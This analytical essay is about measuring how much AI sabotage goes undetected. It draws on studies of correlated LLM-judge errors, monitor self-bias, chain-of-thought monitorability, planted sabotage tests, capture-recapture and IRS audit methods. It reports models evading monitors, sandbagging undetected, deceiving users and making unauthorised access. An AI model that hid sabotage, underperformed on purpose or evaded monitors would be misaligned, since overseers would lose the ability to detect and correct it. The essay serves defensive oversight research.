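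Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Some overlap is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the overlap was greater for models from the same company, and for more accurate models even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

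This affects models that judge other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the rest, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It overrated models from its own company by more. Using a very different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of automated judge made correlated errors, despite coming from different vendors.

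A model can also be too lenient towards its own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions both in a fresh conversation and as a follow-up in the conversation where the model had apparently just taken the action. The follow-up ratings were often more favourable. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe code change. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias.

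The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, so testing a monitor on a fixed set of examples can make it look more reliable than it will be in use. This bias is less of a concern for a monitor that reads a finished session from the outside, as OpenAI's does, because that is closer to the fresh conversation in the experiment.

A human reviewer may complement an AI monitor better than a second AI monitor would. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT's reviews contained only 10% of the 447 improvements that human reviewers had suggested for the same code. ChatGPT also raised many issues that the people hadn't, and about 40% of those were meaningful. So people and models notice different things, at least in ordinary code review, and each misses a lot.

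These studies show that two models can fail together without intending to, so independence is a poor default assumption. None of the studies tested models that were deliberately hiding something from a monitor.

### Platforms have adversaries too

Spammers, scammers and propagandists also hide from reviewers, and platforms still produce useful prevalence estimates. One could reply that AI developers should expect to produce useful estimates too.

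This argument works well for violations that people have to recognise before they do harm. A hateful post hurts its target only if the target recognises it as hateful, and a reviewer can usually recognise it too. Disguising the post well enough to fool every reviewer would also hide it from most of its intended audience. Sabotage is different because it does the most harm when nobody recognises it.

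Scams are in between, because the victim has to believe the offer but will usually notice the missing money later. Platforms can then learn about the scam from the victim. Sabotage may also be discovered through its effects, such as a program failing, but the developer then has to work out whether the cause was sabotage or an honest mistake.

Platforms also face many separate adversaries with different levels of skill. The clumsy ones get caught, and investigators can study them to learn what the careful ones might be doing. A developer facing thousands of copies of one model may not see the same range of skill. Platform sampling also fails when an adversary shows reviewers something different from what users see, as with cloaked ads.

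### Most known misbehaviour is in plain view

Another reply is that current models don't seem to hide their misbehaviour very well. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and took some step to deceive. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

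METR's list includes only incidents that were caught, so it would look the same if models had concealed a thousand others. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or report.

The list is still useful evidence. If models were already good at concealment, we would expect a range of attempts, including many that nearly worked and left traces. Only five of the 44 cases come close to that. This makes a large number of perfectly hidden cases less plausible for the models on the list, although it doesn't give a numerical limit. The list also covers only a particular period, and the falsified transcripts in July suggest that later models may attempt more.

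### What written reasoning can reveal

The most promising reply is that a monitor can often read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. If the model plans sabotage in that reasoning, the plan is visible even when the finished work looks honest. Access to the reasoning therefore raises r(concealed).

In METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher standing in for a misaligned model got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

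Developers can't count on keeping this advantage. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper describing written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model had become harder to monitor this way.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. The system card passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* defines monitorability as how much incriminating information the written reasoning contains when the model misbehaves. Astra was less likely to include such information and better at controlling what it wrote. The Stack reported that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's for most output lengths.

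When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes escaped detection on sabotage tasks. This shows that r(concealed) can be low for a model that tries to evade monitoring, even when the monitor can read its reasoning. OpenAI stresses that its findings rest largely on tests with such instructions, so they don't show that Astra conceals sabotage in normal use. It also found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it says Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

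Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) described experts' concern about looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers several times, which allows more reasoning to happen without words. Their main worry was that other companies would copy OpenAI and take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

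A model can also receive fewer flags because it is harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more severe misbehaviour. Suppose Sol had received 100 correct flags from a monitor with 80% recall, which implies 125 violations. If the monitor's recall had fallen to 40% for Astra, 50 correct flags would also imply 125 violations. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is better behaved, and there is no evidence that recall fell by half. But to confirm the improvement from flag counts, OpenAI would have to measure the monitor's recall again for each new model.

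## Estimating what reviewers and monitors miss

A developer can try to estimate how often its reviewers recognise concealed violations by planting known violations, comparing what two detectors catch, comparing reviewers with one another, or checking how the work turned out.

### Planted cases

A developer can slip known violations into a set of ordinary transcripts and count how many the reviewers flag. If they flag all 60 of 60, the rule of three, applied to misses, gives a miss rate of at most about 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, at 95% confidence. Their recall is then at least about 95%. Even a few misses would lower that minimum substantially.

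| Caught out of 60 | Recall in the test | 95% lower limit on recall |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 95% |
| 57 | 95% | 88% |
| 30 | 50% | 39% |

If the reviewers who caught all 60 then find nothing in a random 30,000 transcripts, the upper limit on violations like the planted ones is about 1 in 7,600. (This uses 97.5% confidence for each step, as before.)

Real violations may differ from the planted ones. Suppose a model commits 100 clumsy violations and 100 careful ones, and the monitor catches 95 of the clumsy ones and 5 of the careful ones. The monitor has then flagged 100 violations and missed 100. A developer that had planted only clumsy violations would estimate recall at 95% and conclude that the monitor had missed about five.

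Testing each type of violation separately helps, but it takes many more cases. If the developer divides 60 cases evenly among six kinds of sabotage, catching all ten of one kind shows only that recall for that kind is at least 74%. Reviewers also shouldn't know they are being tested, since the code review experiments showed that people find more flaws when told to look for them.

A platform has plenty of material to plant because it can reuse posts that specialists have already judged to be violations. These posts are realistic because they came from real users, but they have been caught before, so they are probably easier to spot than violations that everyone missed.

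No such stock of real cases exists for sabotage by AI models, so researchers have to invent them. One way is to tell a model to sabotage its work and see whether a monitor notices. Anthropic (2025) described several such tests in a pilot report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4. In SHADE-Arena, the model received a harmless main task and a harmful side task, and had to complete the side task without getting caught. When it could reason at length in writing, it could not keep the side task out of its reasoning, which made it much easier to catch than an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In another test, Opus 4 had to do machine learning research badly on purpose. It generally either did the work adequately or sabotaged it obviously enough for a monitor to catch.

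These results are reassuring only if they reflect the model's full ability. Anthropic said it was not highly confident that they did, and that better prompts could plausibly improve them noticeably. A model could also fail on purpose to appear harmless. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for Opus 4, which would have had to plan the deception without writing any of it down.

A developer can partly address the problem by having its best people write the planted cases. If they are better at hiding sabotage than the model is, recall on their cases should be a cautious estimate of recall on the model's. The METR researcher who got past Anthropic's monitors while posing as a misaligned model did roughly this. The argument weakens as models become better than people at writing code, and it doesn't cover tricks those people didn't think of.

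### Two detectors and their overlap

Capture-recapture needs no planted cases. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish there are. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. With violations, the two catches are the lists of violations found by two detectors.

Suppose detector A finds 40 violations, detector B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. A found 20 of B's 30, so its recall appears to be two thirds. If A's 40 are two thirds of all violations, the total is 60. The general formula is

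estimated total = (A's count × B's count) ÷ number found by both

or 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

| | Found by B | Missed by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found by A** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Missed by A** | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 |
| **Total** | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The two detectors together found 50 different violations and missed an estimated 10 others. With counts this small, the 95% range for the total is 50 to about 70.

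The formula assumes that a violation B has found is no easier for A to find than any other. If there were also 200 concealed violations that neither detector could recognise, both lists would stay the same and the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 260. The developer would think the two detectors had together caught 83% of violations, when they had caught 19%.

The estimate can fail even if both detectors catch some concealed violations. If each had a 5% chance of catching any given concealed violation, independently of the other, A would find about 50 violations, B would find about 40, and 20 or 21 would be on both lists. The estimate would rise only to about 98. Violations that are hard for both detectors to catch are underrepresented on both lists.

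Other failures push the estimate up. If 10 of A's 40 were false alarms, the correct calculation would be 30 × 30 ÷ 20, or 45. If a platform uses its classifier and user reports as the two detectors but removes posts as soon as the classifier flags them, users can't report those posts, so the overlap is far too small and the estimate far too high. To avoid this, the platform could let the classifier score a random set of posts without acting on them, which means knowingly leaving some violations up. An easier option is to give the same sample to two groups of reviewers who don't see each other's labels.

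For AI models, two monitors that run on similar language models are a poor pair, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Pairing a monitor with a company's own staff works better. OpenAI's monitor flagged every internal incident that employees had reported separately. If there were ten such reports, all ten would be on both lists, and the formula would give zero missed incidents. But that estimate would leave out sabotage that looks like honest work, because both the monitor and the staff would miss it.

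With a third detector, the developer can check whether any two of them catch the same violations more often than chance would explain, but this gives no information about violations that all three miss.

### Differences between tax examiners

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Its research showed that these audits miss some income because examiners vary in how much they find. Economists have used that variation to estimate the missed income, with a method called detection-controlled estimation.

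Suppose two examiners each audit many similar returns. One finds an average of $1,000 of hidden income per return and the other $500. The returns are alike, so the second examiner must be missing at least half of what is there. How much both of them miss depends on how good the better examiner is:

| Share the better examiner finds | True hidden income per return | Share the other finds | True total ÷ total found |
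|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | 50% | 1.33 |
| 80% | $1,250 | 40% | 1.67 |
| 50% | $2,000 | 25% | 2.67 |

The last column is the number by which the IRS would have to multiply what its audits found. The data show that one examiner finds twice as much as the other, but something else is needed to determine which row is true.

Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, settled it by modelling evasion and detection together:

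- Evasion = X₁β₁ + ε₁, or zero if that is negative.
- Share detected = X₂β₂ + ε₂, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1.
- Amount found in the audit = evasion × share detected.

X₁ holds facts about the taxpayer, such as income, marginal tax rate and whether the person runs a business. X₂ holds facts about the audit, including how complex the return was, how senior the examiner was and which examiner did it. The β terms are weights to estimate, and the ε terms are random variation that follows a bell curve.

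If an audit finds nothing, either the taxpayer hid nothing or the examiner missed what the taxpayer hid. The model adds the probabilities of these two cases. If an audit finds $1,000, the taxpayer may have hidden $1,000, all of which the examiner found, or $2,000, of which the examiner found half, and so on for every larger amount. The computer then searches for the weights that make the actual audit results most probable.

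Feinstein used 2,267 audits of 1982 returns and 3,050 audits of 1985 returns. In each year, 43 examiners had done at least 15 audits, enough to estimate a separate detection rate for each examiner. The rates varied widely, even after allowing for the kinds of taxpayers each examiner audited. On average, examiners found about half of the hidden income, so the detected amount must be multiplied by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985 to estimate the total, with 90% intervals of roughly 1.6 to 2.4 for these multipliers.

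These multipliers depend on the assumed bell curves, which let the model choose between the rows of the table. Feinstein warned that the overall level of detection is much harder to estimate than the differences between examiners, because the same amount of detected evasion could mean a lot of evasion and poor detection, or less evasion and good detection. The best examiners found from about 75% to more than 90% of evasion, depending on the version of the model. The estimates also implied that examiners were slightly worse at spotting inflated deductions than hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail and most people in the field think they are easier to check. When Feinstein instead assumed that examiners caught every inflated deduction, the 1985 multiplier rose from 1.96 to 2.77.

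### The official tax gap

The IRS uses the method in its official estimates of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, explained that the IRS estimates what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found and scales up the audit results to match. For 2014–2016, this adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost to underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For people who run their own businesses, it raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

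By design, the adjustment leaves out violations that even the best examiner would miss. IRS officials told GAO that it could be too low for this reason, or too high if some examiners wrongly report violations and the model scales up everyone else's results to match. They didn't know which error was larger. In one pilot, the IRS had specialists in very wealthy taxpayers look at returns with incomes above $30 million that its usual examiners were also assessing. The specialists generally picked out different possible problems, which suggests that the adjustment does leave some violations out, since it doesn't include these problems if the usual examiners rarely find them.

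The latest official estimate of the gross tax gap is $696 billion for 2022, according to Johnson in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The IRS projected this figure from the 2014–2016 audits and published it in October 2024. It has delayed the update due in autumn 2025. GAO reports that the IRS has been working with an outside group on a new way to estimate undetected underpayment.

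The IRS publishes no margin of error for the tax gap. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) used simulations that included undetected cases to estimate losses from deliberate fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. A range this wide seems to reflect what anyone can know about undetected fraud more fairly than an estimate with no margin of error.

A platform could apply the method to its labelled samples by assigning items to reviewers at random and comparing how many violations each one finds. Each reviewer would have to label far more items than an IRS examiner has to audit, because violations are much rarer than understated income. Feinstein's examiners found understated income on about two thirds of returns, so 15 audits gave a rough idea of an examiner's ability. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a reviewer would have to label 10,000 views to see about ten violations. The platform would also have to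 confirm every flag, because the model assumes that examiners never report evasion that isn't there, and a reviewer who flagged harmless posts would otherwise look better at finding violations than they are.

When sabotage is concealed, all the reviewers may find nothing, which leaves no differences between them to learn from.

### Redoing a sample of the work

The developer can also have someone else redo a random sample of finished tasks. This avoids the main difficulty with concealment, which is spotting the trick, because the person comparing the two results only has to notice that one of them is wrong.

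Suppose reviewers have passed 100,000 tasks. The developer has 300 of them redone and finds that three of the original results were seriously wrong. That is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so reviewers passed between 200 and 2,900 bad results. Some or all of these may be honest mistakes, but the developer can use 2.9% as an upper limit on sabotage that changes results in this way without deciding which ones were deliberate.

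Redoing tasks to check for sabotage takes a lot of work, since redoing 300 without finding an error would only bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 1%. It works best for tasks with one right answer. If two honest researchers can reasonably reach different conclusions, a difference between their results proves little. Comparing results can also miss some sabotage, because a program with a hidden back door may pass every test that a version without one passes. The second worker must be independent, because another copy of the same model might sabotage the task in the same way.

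The IRS tried something similar in 1976. After the normal audits, other examiners rechecked some of the returns using records that the first examiners didn't normally have, and found considerable extra evasion. The IRS used the results, along with special studies of items such as tips, to calculate multipliers from 1.0 to 3.28 for different types of income and deduction. For taxpayers who filed returns in 1982, this approach gave a tax gap of $46.2 billion, and Feinstein got $47 billion from the differences between examiners.

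That agreement is encouraging because the two methods rest on different assumptions, but it is weaker evidence about income that left no record and that no examiner found, since both methods could miss it. The study also suggests giving the second reviewer new evidence as well as the same file. For an AI agent, the new evidence could be logs from the outside systems it contacted, which the agent may not be able to alter. For platforms, the nearest equivalent is banks' fraud records, which they could check suspicious ads against. A hateful post has no later result to check, so the platform can only label it again.

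### Searching old records after an incident

Developers sometimes discover violations long after they happen. In August 2026, one developer learned of unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal that had happened in June. In July, Anthropic reviewed evaluations it had run since April and found unauthorised access that it had not noticed at the time.

A search like this gives a minimum for the number of missed violations. If a developer looks back over six months of records and finds three break-ins, it missed at least three. To estimate the total, it would need to know the search's recall, the share of such cases the search finds. If the search finds half, the true number is probably around six, and if it finds a tenth, around thirty. People usually design these searches after an incident, to look for more of the same, so the results are little help in estimating other kinds of violation.

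They also don't give a rate unless the developer knows how many sessions the search covered and how those sessions were chosen. Three cases in the 1,000 most suspicious sessions would be 0.3% of those sessions. The rate over all sessions could be far lower, or higher if the method for choosing suspicious sessions was poor.

Even so, a minimum can refute a claim. One confirmed break-in shows that a clean record for that period was wrong. Recent records also need time before anyone relies on them, because some violations are discovered late. If violations often come to light two or three months afterwards, a developer that reports on a quarter the week after it ends will leave many of them out. Waiting helps only with violations that somebody eventually notices, and the delay in noticing them gives no information about the ones that never surface.

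Platforms recheck old content more routinely. After they identify a new scam, they can search old ads for the same link or payment account and remove what they find. This helps enforcement, but the number of matches isn't an estimate of how many scams they missed.

### Arguing for low risk without a measured limit

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports instead combine several pieces of evidence that a harmful model would have trouble getting past all at once. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". Its definition of sabotage covers a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, even if by mistake.

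The report makes four main claims:

1. Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
2. Behavioural tests, monitoring and a limited look at the model's internal workings found no sign of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
4. The model's ability to reason without writing its thoughts down, and to carry out long plans, is too limited for it to do ambitious harm past the company's monitoring and security.

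Anthropic says that none of the first three claims is enough by itself to rule out dangerous goals. It then describes eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as planting back doors in code or corrupting the training data of later models.

The reports give no measured upper limit on sabotage. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic said it didn't understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works and where it could fail. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 20% chance that tests would miss them, and a 20% chance that such a model would then get past the monitors. The chance of all three is 0.2%. But a model that can deceive the tests is probably also good at deceiving monitors. If its chance of getting past them were 90%, the chance of all three would be 0.9%.

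Some of the evidence for the first claim comes from deliberately creating misaligned models, which is like planting test cases except that the whole model is planted. Anthropic found that models it had trained to lie about certain things usually admitted it when pressed. In one project, it needed heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, and more training to stop the model from readily confessing. This suggests that small accidents in training don't easily produce a skilled deceiver, although most of these experiments used models less capable than Opus 4.6. Anthropic also had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, check whether any of its training tasks rewarded seeking power. None of the tasks that Opus 4.5 managed to grade scored above 18 out of 100, but this check could miss a blind spot that both models share.

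The first claim also depends on experience. Anthropic argues that people have used its earlier models so widely that they would probably have seen warning signs of dangerous goals. This is reasonable, but only if somebody notices the signs. The unauthorised access that Anthropic found in July had gone unnoticed for up to three months. This delay shows that a few months without warning signs after a release are weaker evidence than they may seem, although the access itself doesn't show that the models had hidden goals. Anthropic accepts that a model might avoid doing anything noticeable for many months, but considers this very unlikely at current levels of ability because it would expect to see some failed attempts first.

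The pilot report relied heavily on Opus 4's limited abilities. The model was unreliable at tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it couldn't reliably cover its tracks even when asked to. By February 2026, Anthropic was describing Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. The newer report still cites limits on the model's abilities, but it has to put more weight on evidence about the model's goals, which is harder to check. Anthropic says its argument from experience can't establish that all future models will be safe.

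METR has reviewed both reports, with access to unredacted versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the Opus 4.6 report generally presented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places. After the pilot, METR's reviewers raised the more basic objection that methods like these would be insufficient once models could subvert the tests or safeguards. They also had to take many of Anthropic's claims on trust, and said their review process would not hold up against a developer trying to game it.
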